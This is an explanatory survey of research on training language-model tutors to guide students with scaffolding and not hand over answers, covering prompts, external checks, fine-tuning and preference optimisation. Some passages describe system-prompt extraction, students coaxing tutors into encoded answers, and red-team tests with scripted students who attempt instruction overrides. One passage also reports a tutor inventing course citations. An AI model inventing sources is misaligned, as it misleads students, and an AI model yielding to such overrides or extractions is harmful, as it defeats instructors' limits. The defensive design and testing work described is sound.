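# Training language models to guide learners' reasoning instead of giving answers

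## Why language models give answers, and what scaffolding asks instead

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are language models that companies have trained further to respond to requests. Tutoring systems that run on them, such as Khanmigo, already reach millions of students, according to the survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). If a student gives a chat assistant a maths problem, it will usually solve it. A human tutor often holds back the solution and asks a question, so that the student learns to solve the next problem alone. Researchers are trying to make models behave more like that tutor, mostly in school mathematics, by changing the models' instructions or training them further.

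Suppose a student is asked how many pencils Maya has left if she buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away a quarter of the pencils. The student writes that 36 minus 4 is 32. A tutor could reply that a quarter of 36 is 9, so Maya has 27 left. Or the tutor could confirm that 36 is right and ask how many pencils each person would get if four friends shared them equally.

A student who gets the worked answer may notice that they took "a quarter" to mean "four", or they may just copy down 27, and the tutor cannot tell which. The question about the four friends makes the student divide 36 by 4, see that 9 is not the number they subtracted, and redo the sum. If they get stuck, the tutor learns where. This question is an attempt at scaffolding, which means help fitted to what the learner can nearly do alone, whereas giving the worked answer is telling. If the tutor instead asks, "A quarter of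 36 is 9, so what is 36 minus 9?", the tutor has already corrected the student's mistake and left only a subtraction. Giving the solution away, whether by stating it or by leaving only trivial work, is usually called answer leakage.

### Why chat models lean towards telling

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, draw on earlier papers about tutoring models to trace models' habit of giving answers to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to continue an enormous body of text, where an answer usually follows a question. Conversations in which someone deliberately withholds an answer they know are rarer. An answer is therefore the most likely continuation of a question, regardless of who is asking or why.

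The second stage trains the model on human ratings. Raters typically compare replies to a single message, and training shifts the model towards the replies they prefer. With the pencil problem, a rater would compare a reply that gives the full working and the number 27 with one that asks a question about four friends. The question may teach better, but its benefit appears only when the student corrects the mistake, perhaps three turns later. The rater doesn't see those turns, so holding information back looks unhelpful.

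Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models assigned to a guiding step and to a direct solution in tutoring dialogues. Before any tutoring-specific training, the models assigned a higher probability to the direct solution. These models had already been trained for chat, so the test does not separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the ratings. Sonkar and colleagues also argue that developers train assistants to be helpful, but that in education "helpful" has to mean something other than a prompt and complete answer. They call training towards that other meaning pedagogical alignment.

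In *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to teach students who had made mistakes in grade-school word problems. Three expert raters each judged 50 replies. ChatGPT revealed the solution 66% of the time and gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time. The researchers also ran whole conversations between ChatGPT and a second language model playing the student. ChatGPT explicitly stated the final answer before the student had reached it in 16% of these conversations within five turns and in 32% within ten. The measured rate therefore depends on what counts as giving the answer away and on whether the percentage refers to replies or conversations.

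These numbers are out of date. The most capable recent models give away answers far less often when asked to tutor, and an explicit instruction can help a lot in practice. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of cybersecurity students, an AI tutor prompted to teach by questioning mostly guided students instead of solving problems for them, although it sometimes responded to similar requests with a solution in one conversation and guidance in another.

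### What scaffolding asks of a tutor

The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in 1976, in an article about a tutor helping children build a pyramid out of wooden pieces. They used it to describe the process that lets a child complete a task the child could not complete alone. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) traces the idea from that article and describes scaffolding as a cycle in which the tutor judges what the learner can do, gives support to match, and judges again, until the learner performs the task independently. The idea is close to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a person can do with help but not yet alone.

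Wood, Bruner and Ross described six things a tutor does when scaffolding, which the web page *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces from a later textbook. The tutor gets the child interested in the task, reduces the number of steps, keeps the child pursuing the goal, points out where the child's work differs from a correct solution, controls frustration, and demonstrates an idealised version of the act. Demonstration was part of scaffolding from the beginning, so a tutor that never tells the student anything is not following the original idea.

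Practising teachers do not follow such a rule either. For the MathDial dataset, Macina and colleagues had 91 people with teaching experience tutor a simulated student. The teachers had to choose a type of move before writing each message. *Focus* moves direct the student to a step that makes progress, as the question about the four friends does. *Probing* moves explore the underlying idea, for example by asking why the student thinks they should subtract 4. *Telling* moves reveal a strategy or an answer, and *generic* moves cover greetings and the like. Telling was the rarest move overall, but it became more common as conversations went on, because students got stuck on a sub-problem they could not solve alone. The teachers judged that they had resolved the student's confusion in almost 89% of conversations, in about 75% mainly through scaffolding questions and in about 14% by revealing most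 of the answer.

Scaffolding also has to be temporary. Pea credits Collins, Brown and Newman with introducing the word "fading" in 1989 for the gradual reduction of support as a learner masters a skill. Pea argues that fading was always intrinsic to the concept, and would not call support scaffolding without it. Permanent support may be useful, as a calculator is, but it lets the learner do the task with the tool without developing the ability to do it alone. A review of a decade of research, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), likewise names fading as one of three key characteristics, along with contingency, meaning that the help depends on the learner's current understanding, and the transfer of responsibility for the task to the learner. It also reports much disagreement about how to conceive of scaffolding and how effective it is.

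This is a demanding standard for a chat model. The question about the four friends may be good scaffolding for a student who confuses a quarter with four, but for one who merely misread the problem it is over-help (more help than the learner needs at that moment), even though it doesn't give away the answer. And if the model's question on the tenth fraction problem is as detailed as its question on the first, its support hasn't faded. Checking whether a tutor fades its support requires following the student beyond a single reply.

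### The assistance dilemma

A tutor that always asks instead of telling may give a student too little help to make progress, but one that helps too much does the student's work. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma in 2007. As Macina, Kapur and Sachan describe it, giving information ensures accuracy and efficiency, while withholding it makes students generate solutions themselves and draw on what they already know. No fixed rule, such as "three hints, then the solution", resolves the dilemma, because the right amount of help depends on the student's state of mind, which the tutor can only infer from what the student writes.

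VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe early evidence from a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, in which tutors helped children assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information to move forward. Three of the tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child how to put everything together and then asking the child to do the same, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Three tutors is a small number, and assembling a puzzle is quite different from doing algebra. The comparison is still relevant because the children who saw a complete demonstration had all the information there was.

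Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, offer a more general account of why the information alone may not be enough. They sort what learners visibly do into four modes:

| Mode | What the learner does | In the pencil problem |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in material without doing anything else | Reads that the answer is 27 |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Copies out the tutor's steps |
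| Constructive | Produces something that goes beyond the material | Explains why subtracting 4 was wrong |
| Interactive | Develops ideas in dialogue with a partner | Defends or revises that explanation when the tutor questions it |

The framework is named after the initials of its four modes, from interactive down to passive. Chi and Wylie hypothesize that learning increases from passive to active to constructive to interactive, and they support this with laboratory and classroom studies of note-taking, concept mapping and self-explanation. The mode depends on the content of the student's output. A student who "explains" a step by repeating the tutor's sentence is still in the active mode, because the student has added no new idea. Similarly, if a tutor writes that a quarter of 36 is 9 and asks for the subtraction, the student produces a number but does hardly any thinking about quarters.

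Chi and Wylie acknowledge that students' visible behaviour doesn't always show how deeply they are thinking. A student who reads a worked solution in silence may be processing it deeply or may be bored, and an observer can't easily tell which. Under their hypothesis, a tutor that gets students to write more makes learning more likely, but the extra writing doesn't prove that the students have learned.

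### How researchers change the behaviour

Three kinds of training recur in this field. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the tutor's replies in example dialogues. It is the most direct method, but as Sonkar and colleagues point out, imitation does not explicitly favour good teaching over the alternatives. The training examples contain only replies to copy, with none marked as worse.

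*Preference optimisation* supplies that contrast by training on pairs of replies to the same conversation, with one reply in each pair marked as better. For the pencil problem, the question about the four friends might be paired with "Maya has 27 left". The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one, using an earlier copy of the model for comparison.

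In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies or conducts whole dialogues, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. The score can come at the end of a conversation, so training can in principle reward a question that helps three turns later, which rating single replies does not allow. Macina, Kapur and Sachan, for example, score whole dialogues of up to 22 turns. The difficulty then lies in the score, which has to stand in for learning. A model trained by preference optimisation or reinforcement learning is called feedback-tuned because it has learned from judgements or effects of its replies as well as from examples.

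Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than real students could reasonably supply, so researchers use a *simulated student*, a language model in the learner's role. The MathDial study gives a capable model a specific mistake and a description of a student to imitate. Macina, Kapur and Sachan instead use a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without giving it a role to play. Its errors are genuine in the sense that it cannot solve the problems reliably. They treat it as a separate question whether skill in teaching this model carries over to teaching people.

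A *model judge* usually evaluates these dialogues. It is a language model that scores a tutor's replies or a whole dialogue against written criteria, such as whether the tutor handed over the solution. Adak and colleagues caution against treating judges and simulated learners as neutral instruments. During training, they determine what the tutor is rewarded for, so their mistakes can end up in the tutor's behaviour.

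### Three different claims

When researchers report that training made a model a better tutor, they may mean that it gives away fewer answers, that it scaffolds well, or that people learn more from it. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Withholding answers is the easiest to establish, because researchers can count leaks once they have defined a leak. But a bad tutor can easily withhold answers too. Macina and colleagues tested a baseline tutor that only asked "What is the next step?" over and over, so it never told the simulated student an answer. The student reached the correct solution within five turns in 25% of conversations, and the figure was still 25% after ten. With ChatGPT, it was 53% after ten turns, but ChatGPT often gave away the answer. In conversations conducted by human teachers, it was 82%, even though the teachers stated the answer first in only 4%.

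A claim about scaffolding needs evidence on whether the help fitted the student's difficulty, which usually comes from expert raters or model judges. The student's success in the conversation is also useful evidence, but a student can succeed because the tutor did most of the thinking.

Whether people have learned depends on what they can do later without the tutor, ideally on new problems and after some time has passed. Only a test of real learners can show this. The tutoring session itself can be misleading, since students with unrestricted access to answers may get through more practice and then do worse alone. Tests of learners are much less common than evaluations of the tutor's replies. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some form, while 34 reported any later outcome for the learner or the task. Only 15 of the 88 trained a model specifically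 for tutoring.

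## Setting limits on help with prompts and checks, before any training

A tutor's builder has to define how much help is too much before choosing how to prevent it. The rule "don't give the answer" is not enough, because a tutor can hold back the 27 in the pencil problem and still do the hard step for the student. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, counts unauthorised help as leakage if it gives the answer, gives the decisive calculation, or is so narrow that the learner no longer constructs the key step. For example, a worked solution that would spoil an exercise may be good teaching once students have handed in their work.

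### Grades of help

A rule about answers doesn't tell a tutor how much help to give short of the answer, so some designers grade the help instead. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for two university courses on data structures that uses a ladder with eight rungs. Pisan wrote it for programming exercises, but it can be carried over to the pencil problem:

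| Rung | Kind of help | In the pencil problem |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "Thanks for showing your working. Keep going." |
| H1 | Restate the problem | "Maya gives away a quarter of her pencils and keeps the rest." |
| H2 | Point to the relevant concept | "Look again at the page on fractions of an amount." |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | "If four friends shared the 36 pencils equally, how many would each get?" |
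| H4 | Describe the approach in words | "Work out how big one quarter is, then take it away from the total." |
| H5 | Work through a different problem | "A quarter of 20 sweets is 5, so 15 are left." |
| H6 | Give an outline with the key parts blank | "36 ÷ __ = __, then 36 − __ = __" |
| H7 | Show the full solution | "36 ÷ 4 = 9, and 36 − 9 = 27." |

The order is partly a matter of judgement. An example from another problem leaves the student plenty to do in a long programming exercise, but in a sum this short, the student has to do little more than put new numbers into the example about sweets. Kadir uses five grades and treats a hint about a subgoal as less revealing than a statement of the relevant concept, whereas Pisan puts the concept below the leading question.

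Both tutors can give the full solution, but students can't unlock it themselves. In Pisan's system, an instructor has to switch it on. Kadir's requires a record of permission for the current problem, which can come from an instructor, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy. In a test, Kadir's system accepted all 20 requests with such a record and rejected all 20 from students who merely claimed to have permission. These restrictions guard against students talking the tutor into giving the answer, but they make both tutors stricter than the practising teachers in the MathDial study, who told students more as they got stuck. A student who has tried every lesser kind of help without success still needs permission to see the solution.

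### Arguments for telling and for withholding

Research on worked examples supports telling beginners quite a lot. In experiments on school algebra in the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied solved problems could solve similar ones faster and with fewer errors than students who practised by solving problems themselves. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution takes up working memory that a beginner needs to notice how the solution works. The advantage shrinks as students learn more, and it can reverse, because a student who already knows the method gains little from reading it again.

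*ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) reports from earlier work that learners who explain worked material to themselves draw more inferences and correct faulty ideas better than learners who only study it. A tutor could therefore show the solution to the problem about sweets and ask the student to explain why it divides by four.

The main argument for withholding help comes from Manu Kapur, a co-author of *The Assistance Dilemma*. In a 2008 study, Kapur gave some groups of students complex, poorly defined problems without support. Their solutions were poor, but they later outperformed students who had started with well-defined problems. Kapur called this productive failure. In the teaching approach that grew out of it, students first attempt a problem they haven't been taught to solve, and then a teacher explains the solution method, building on their attempts. A tutor that never explains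 the method omits the second step.

The two lines of research differ mainly on whether students should get the explanation before or after their attempt. Neither supports a tutor that only asks questions. Pisan's system partly follows both, since it permits more help for students with low mastery of a topic and less for those with high mastery, who then have to struggle more.

### What a prompt can do

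The easiest way to impose limits is a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation and the model takes into account in every reply. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) got the model to print the prompt behind it, and several approaches gave the same result. Under this prompt, the model should find out the student's level, build on what the student already knows, use hints and small steps, and check that the student can restate the idea. The central rule is in capitals: "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM."

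A prompt can also include exceptions. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces the instructions that Anthropic's assistant Claude provides for a calculus course. Claude should ask leading questions when a student is working through a problem and should not solve homework, but it should produce flashcards and study guides directly on request. The instructions also call for a balance between questioning and direct instruction but don't specify where it lies, so they leave the assistance dilemma to the model.

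Short, fixed instructions can produce highly rated replies. Gai and colleagues gave a tutor model single lines of Java code with learners' explanations, and told it either to ask for a fuller explanation or to ask one question about the likely gap. A separate model judge gave these replies average scores of 4.60 and 4.66 out of 5. When the tutor could see the code but not the learner's explanation, the average fell to 2.82. Three teaching assistants who rated a smaller sample also scored this condition lower, but by a smaller margin. Showing the model the learner's own attempt may therefore matter more than refining the prompt's wording.

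### Study modes in late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the company began with a prompt because it could revise the instructions quickly in response to students' feedback, even though this meant accepting some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. OpenAI planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) still described study mode as powered by system instructions.

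OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a help page current in early December 2026, states that the mode works with whichever chat models the user has and may sometimes give a direct answer. Users can turn it off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box, unless their school requires it. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced reminders that redirect teenagers to study mode when they appear to be taking a shortcut on homework, and a setting that lets parents choose hours when study mode is on by default.

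Anthropic's learning modes also consist of instructions. Claude's chat app used to offer a Learning style in a menu, but Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* tells users to install it as a "skill", a set of instructions that Claude loads for a particular task. The company's programming tool, Claude Code, has its own Learning style. According to *Output styles*, it changes the system prompt so that Claude leaves small but important pieces of code for the user to write.

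Google's Guided Learning runs on Gemini models that have had some training for teaching. Kadir notes that, since the 2.5 series, Google has built into Gemini the abilities of LearnLM, its version of Gemini tuned for tutoring. Google may well use instructions on top of that training. Phillips announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (November 2026) that Google was bringing Guided Learning to Classroom and Search. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* that the Classroom release is worldwide, while the Search version is a pilot in selected US schools.

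### Enforcing the limit outside the model

Pisan argues that a prompt alone is not reliable enough because it has to do too much at once. It must make the model be warm, ask questions, stay accurate and withhold solutions, and these aims conflict when a frustrated student demands the answer. Pisan's tutor therefore uses ordinary program code to decide how much help to allow.

When a student sends a message, a small language model first labels it, for example as a genuine question, an attempt or a demand for the solution. A component called the policy core then sets the highest rung of the ladder that the reply may reach. It relies mainly on stored records of what the student has mastered; it is not a language model and never reads the message. During a mastery exam, the policy core allows almost no help. If a student shows faulty code and asks for help, it allows at least H4 even when the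 student's record is strong, because someone who understands the concept may still need a debugging hint.

The student's words still have some indirect influence, because a model reads them to produce the labels. A student who disguised a demand for the solution as a debugging question could raise the ceiling to H4, but H4 allows no code.

The language model that talks to the student receives the ceiling as an instruction and drafts a reply. A detector, also ordinary code, then removes anything that looks like a solution in C++, the language used in the courses. It also looks for code in encoded form, because someone in the real logs had talked the model into disguising an answer that way. The detector's known gaps include solutions that the model describes in plain prose or writes in another programming language.

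On risky turns, such as a question about code when the ceiling forbids code, a second language model judges the draft. This judge receives the ceiling, the draft and any course material the system has looked up, but not the student's message, so the student can't argue with the judge. It can allow the draft, send it back for revision or block it. The tutor model can revise the draft once, and if the detector still flags it, the student receives a stock reply. Pisan prefers revision to blocking because students who meet too many refusals may go back to an ordinary chatbot.

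### How the tutor over-helped

Pisan tested the system with four scripted students instead of real ones. One is honest but stuck, one repeatedly demands the code, one uses excuses such as "my TA said it is fine", and one tries to override the tutor's instructions. The two main targets were for the judge to send back no more than 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and for at least 95% of replies to stay within the ceiling when students apply pressure. A stronger model audited the replies to measure the second rate.

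| Run | Honest help sent back | Replies within the ceiling | Changes since the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% in fact | None |
| 2 | 43% | 96% | Auditor sees the course material; stricter code detector; at least H4 for students who show code |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Tutor cites only material it has retrieved; at least H4 for any question involving code; judge's reasons recorded |
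| Final | 0% | 100% | Low-rung replies may not name the bug or the fix; general programming facts need no source |

The 54% in the first run was partly a measurement error. The auditor did not have the course material, so it marked valid citations as unsupported. The remaining violations were fragments of code, such as function signatures and templates with blanks, which the detector had classified as harmless. A stricter detector removed them, but the judge was still sending back 43% of legitimate help. Pisan didn't know why until the system began recording the judge's reasons.

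Two-thirds of those rejections involved invented citations. The tutor's instructions required it to ground every claim about the course in retrieved material, and when the search found nothing relevant, it made up a source. In the other third, the tutor gave code that the ceiling did not allow. The small labelling model had classed "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question rather than an attempt, so the H4 minimum had not applied.

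The tutor no longer gave code, but it still helped too much by telling students exactly what the bug was, for instance that they had written "less than or equal" where they needed "less than". Such a hint complies with a rule against showing code but leaves the student nothing to work out. Pisan then changed the instructions for low rungs so that the tutor points to the area of the problem and asks one leading question.

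The final scores are based on very little data. Each run had about two dozen turns, so the rise from 96% to 100% is a difference of roughly one reply. Even if the turns were independent, zero violations in 24 would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 12%. Pisan also made each fix in response to failures on the same scripted students, so the last run doesn't show how the tutor handles new tactics.

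### Replacing replies before release

Kadir adjusted the rules of an automatic checker until it classified all 200 cases in a development set correctly. On 200 new cases that tested encoded answers, the checker caught none of the leaks, while a language model caught 83% of them.

The full system chooses one of five grades of help, has a language model draft a reply, and then checks the draft against that grade. If the draft fails, the student gets a stock reply for that grade. For the main comparison, Kadir used 599 replies drafted by Gemini 3.5. Three other runs of Gemini models judged whether the replies contained leaks. At least two of the three judges flagged 181 of the unchecked replies. With the strictest check, they flagged none, but the system had replaced 581 of the 599 drafts with stock replies. Average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

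A program that always gave a fixed scaffolding reply, with no draft from Gemini, also avoided majority flags and scored slightly higher for helpfulness (1.37) than the strictest check.

Kadir then tested the system against 480 attempts to extract answers to 40 problems it had not seen. The number of attempts flagged by a majority of model judges fell from 42 to 8, and the system used a stock reply in 336 of 800 turns. Six of the eight remaining failures were on the same problem. Three human raters also examined 120 matched pairs of checked and unchecked conversations. Where a majority of raters gave a clear verdict, they found leaks in 32 of 117 unchecked conversations and 16 of 119 checked ones. The model judges had flagged only about a tenth of the conversations in which the human majority saw a leak, so answers can get through even when the judges flag nothing.

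### The case for training

When a check blocks a bad reply, the student still needs a good one. Kadir's stock replies give away less of the answer because they contain less information, and all three human raters found the checked conversations less helpful. If training made the model draft suitable hints, a check would have less to reject. Pisan's last round of fixes also suggests a need for better drafting, because even when a rule forbids naming the bug, the model still has to find a question that leads the particular student to it.

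Extra components also make students wait longer. A reply in Pisan's system can require five calls to language models: one to label the message, one to suggest a teaching move, one to draft, one to judge and one to revise. Gai and colleagues tested adding a single call that diagnosed the learner's explanation before the tutor replied. Replies took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 seconds with the fixed instructions, and neither the model judge nor the teaching assistants found a reliable improvement. The diagnosis also missed most errors, labelling as incorrect only 26 of the 265 explanations that experts had rated as far from correct. All the replies passed the system's automatic test, because it checked only that the "answer" field was empty, not whether the question gave the answer away.

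Prompts and external checks have two advantages over training. An instructor can read a help ladder and change it the same day, which is why Pisan keeps the teaching rules outside the model. Ordinary code can also guarantee that every reply goes through a check, which training cannot do. A developer could use both, with training to improve the drafts and checks to catch the remaining failures.

Neither Pisan nor Kadir shows how much training would add. Pisan used commercial models without further training. Kadir tested Gemini 2.5, which includes LearnLM's abilities, with a tutoring prompt and no checks. A majority of judges flagged only 19 of its 599 replies, and its helpfulness was close to that of the unchecked Gemini 3.5. But later versions of Gemini also include LearnLM's abilities, and the underlying models differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tutoring training.

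## Training on tutoring dialogues and on ranked replies

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a collection of tutoring conversations. For each tutor message, the developer shows the model the conversation up to that point and adjusts the model to make the tutor's actual message more probable. For the pencil problem, the model would see the problem and the student's "36 minus 4 is 32", and training would raise the probability of the tutor's question about the four friends. After thousands of these examples, the model should continue a new conversation roughly as the tutors in the data would have.

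If a tutor in the training dialogues wrote "Try again", the model learns to write that too, whether or not it helped the student. How well the model tutors therefore depends heavily on the dialogues, and good ones are scarce because privacy rules and practical obstacles make most real tutoring sessions unavailable.

### Where the dialogues come from

MathDial is a common choice of tutoring dialogues for training. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) splits MathDial's 2,861 conversations into 18,609 training examples. Real teachers wrote the tutoring messages, but GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the students' messages.

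SocraticLM, a tutor from 2024, is a small open model, ChatGLM3-6B, fine-tuned on about 35,000 conversations generated by language models. The models played a dean, a teacher and a student, with the teacher guiding the student through questions. Petukhova and colleagues got over 171,000 training examples from these conversations, about nine times as many as from MathDial. But every conversation ends with the student reaching the correct solution, so a model trained on them gets no examples of sessions in which questioning fails.

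Real tutoring dialogues are the hardest to obtain. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used more than 100,000 hours of sessions from Polygence, where Perczel and Chow work. The company matches students with expert mentors for projects lasting four to six months. It had first spent about a year trying to build a tutor with prompts alone, but each new situation required more elaborate instructions. For training, the researchers transcribed the recordings and had a language model correct grammar, remove fillers such as "gotcha", merge consecutive messages from the same speaker, and take out references to the tutor's own life.

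### What imitation teaches

Perczel and colleagues compared human tutors with commercial models on six measures of conversation:

| Measure | Human tutors | Most untuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor message | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per message that contains any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Messages before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
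| Known facts about the student that the tutor uncovers | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Asks about coding skills before a coding project | nearly always | 50–80% |

Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on the transcripts moved both models towards the human figures on all six measures. It doubled the students' share of the conversation and made conversations about 50% longer. Models seem to learn the form of tutoring by imitation more easily than its purpose. Message length and the number of questions changed early in training, but the models took much longer to learn to find out about the student, and they still uncovered far less than the human tutors had.

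All six measures come from conversations with a simulated student, which the researchers had tuned on the same records. None of the measures shows whether the tutor gave away answers or whether anyone learned. Many of the projects, such as recording a podcast, have no single answer to give away. Perczel and colleagues also acknowledge that a prompt with rules such as "always ask about the student's coding background" could produce high scores on all six without good teaching.

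Results in mathematics are less encouraging. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the teachers' messages in MathDial. GPT-4o graded the teachers' and the model's replies for teaching quality on a scale of 1 to 10. The teachers averaged 6.97 and the model 4.73. The teachers gave a useful hint in 49% of their messages, and the model did in 21%. Many of the teachers' messages were short and only asked the student to retry. A teacher may do that after judging that the student can find the mistake without help, and the model may have copied the short message without first judging whether the student could.

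The same Llama model scored 8.93 after being trained to imitate GPT-4o's replies instead. Part of that difference may come from GPT-4o giving higher scores to replies in its own style, since it wrote the examples and graded the results.

SocraticLM also asks questions that sound Socratic but often don't address the student's mistake. Petukhova and colleagues gave it conversations in which students had made mistakes and found that it often asked general questions about the task. Two model judges, GPT-5 and a small model called LoMTL that was built to assess tutoring, each rated only about 5% of its factually correct replies as clearly identifying the mistake. LoMTL gave partial credit to most of the rest, but GPT-5 did not. SocraticLM is built on an old, small model and was not given the correct solution, but a question that ignores the student's error is still poor scaffolding.

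### Does imitation weaken the model's own problem solving?

A tutor has to understand a problem in order to help with it, so training that damages the model's reasoning could cancel out any gain in teaching style. Adak and colleagues cite a study by Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), which found that training on student–tutor dialogues made models worse at reasoning and common sense, and less factual and truthful. That study was about a single model serving as both student and tutor. A likely cause is that a model trained to reproduce students' messages also learns their mistakes. Training only on the tutor's messages should reduce this problem, although any narrow training can displace other skills.

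Imitation can also make a tutor's replies more accurate. Petukhova and colleagues used GPT-5 to check replies for factual errors, such as a wrong number or an invented detail of the student's work. Before training, 13.7% of replies from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, passed the check. After fine-tuning on tutoring data, 46.3% passed, even when the model saw only the dialogue. The figure rose to 59.7% when the model was also given the correct solution and told whether the student was right. This result doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a model can describe a student's work more accurately without getting better at solving problems. It does suggest that a tutor should receive a checked solution instead of having to solve the problem while it teaches.

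### Why Google moved from imitation to instructions

In a technical report from May 2024, Google's LearnLM team described training a model to imitate tutors by fine-tuning it on a mixture of human-written and synthetic tutoring data. By December, when the team published *LearnLM* (2024), it had changed its approach after talking to schools, education companies and Google's own product teams.

These discussions had convinced the team that nobody could define ideal tutoring for every age, subject and culture. The same model needs to behave differently in a school that wants students to struggle than in a revision app that offers quick explanations. Developers mostly wanted a model that would follow their instructions, including "do not give away the answer", even when a student tried to get around them. Maintaining a separate fine-tuned model for each product was also expensive, and developers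 had to repeat the fine-tuning whenever a better general model appeared.

The team therefore trained the model to follow teaching instructions. Each example conversation now opens with an instruction describing how its tutor behaves. If the tutor withholds the answer, the instruction is to withhold it. Vague instructions were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore text that did not help it predict the tutor's messages.

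The team also asked raters to judge how well sample replies followed the instructions, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its scores for reinforcement learning. Imitation had improved instruction following somewhat, but the team found reinforcement learning significantly more effective. Raters could notice subtle differences in how a reply interpreted an instruction midway through a long conversation.

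Google mixed this material into the general training of its Gemini models, instead of adding a tutoring stage at the end, to teach the new behaviour without making the models lose reasoning ability, factual knowledge or safety training. The instructions make the mixture possible because a model can learn to withhold an answer under one instruction and give it under another.

To test the trained model, education experts played students in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the transcripts. Their average preference for LearnLM was 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, 31% over GPT-4o and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures average answers on a seven-point scale, so they do not mean that 13% more experts chose LearnLM. Both Google models received the same instructions, so the 13% is the best estimate of what the training added to a prompt. The gain is modest, and it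 reflects experts' opinions of conversations with people playing students. Google only later used LearnLM in classrooms.

With this approach, whoever writes the instructions has to resolve the assistance dilemma. If the instructions allow too much help, a model that follows them perfectly will over-help. The method also does not make the model withhold answers when a student uses it without such instructions.

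### How preference optimisation works

The earlier copy of the model that direct preference optimisation uses for comparison is called the reference, and it stays frozen during training. For each reply in a pair, the method compares the reply's probability under the two models:

r = ln (probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the reference)

This log-ratio is positive if training has made the reply more probable and negative if it has made it less so. Writing r₊ for the preferred reply and r₋ for the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

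loss = −ln σ(β × (r₊ − r₋)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the setting β.

In the pair from the pencil problem, the question about the four friends is preferred to "Maya has 27 left". At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln σ(0) = −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. If training raises r₊ to 2 and lowers r₋ to −1, the question becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the bare answer about 0.37 times as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.3), or about 0.554.

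With β at 0.5, the same change would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.201. Moving further from the reference could then lower the loss only a little, so a higher β tends to keep the model closer to the reference. Scarlatos and colleagues chose 0.1 because they needed the model to move a long way.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.554, even though both replies would have become less probable. The method therefore trains the model to favor a question over a bare answer, but does not guarantee that it will ask that question. For this reason, developers usually fine-tune the model on good replies first. *EduDial* (2025), for example, describes fine-tuning a model on the five stages of a lesson and then using DPO to teach it which strategies suit which type of student.

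### An early test on synthetic preferences

Sonkar and colleagues applied this method to tutoring in 2024 and made the general case for it. They had GPT-4 generate conversations about topics from biology textbooks. Before each message, the tutor had to record how it assessed the student's answer, what it would do next, and which part of the problem the student was working on.

The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on 600 of these conversations. They then had GPT-4 and each fine-tuned model reply at the same points in new conversations. Wherever GPT-4's record differed from the fine-tuned model's, the researchers marked GPT-4's reply as the preferred one, without having a teacher compare the two.

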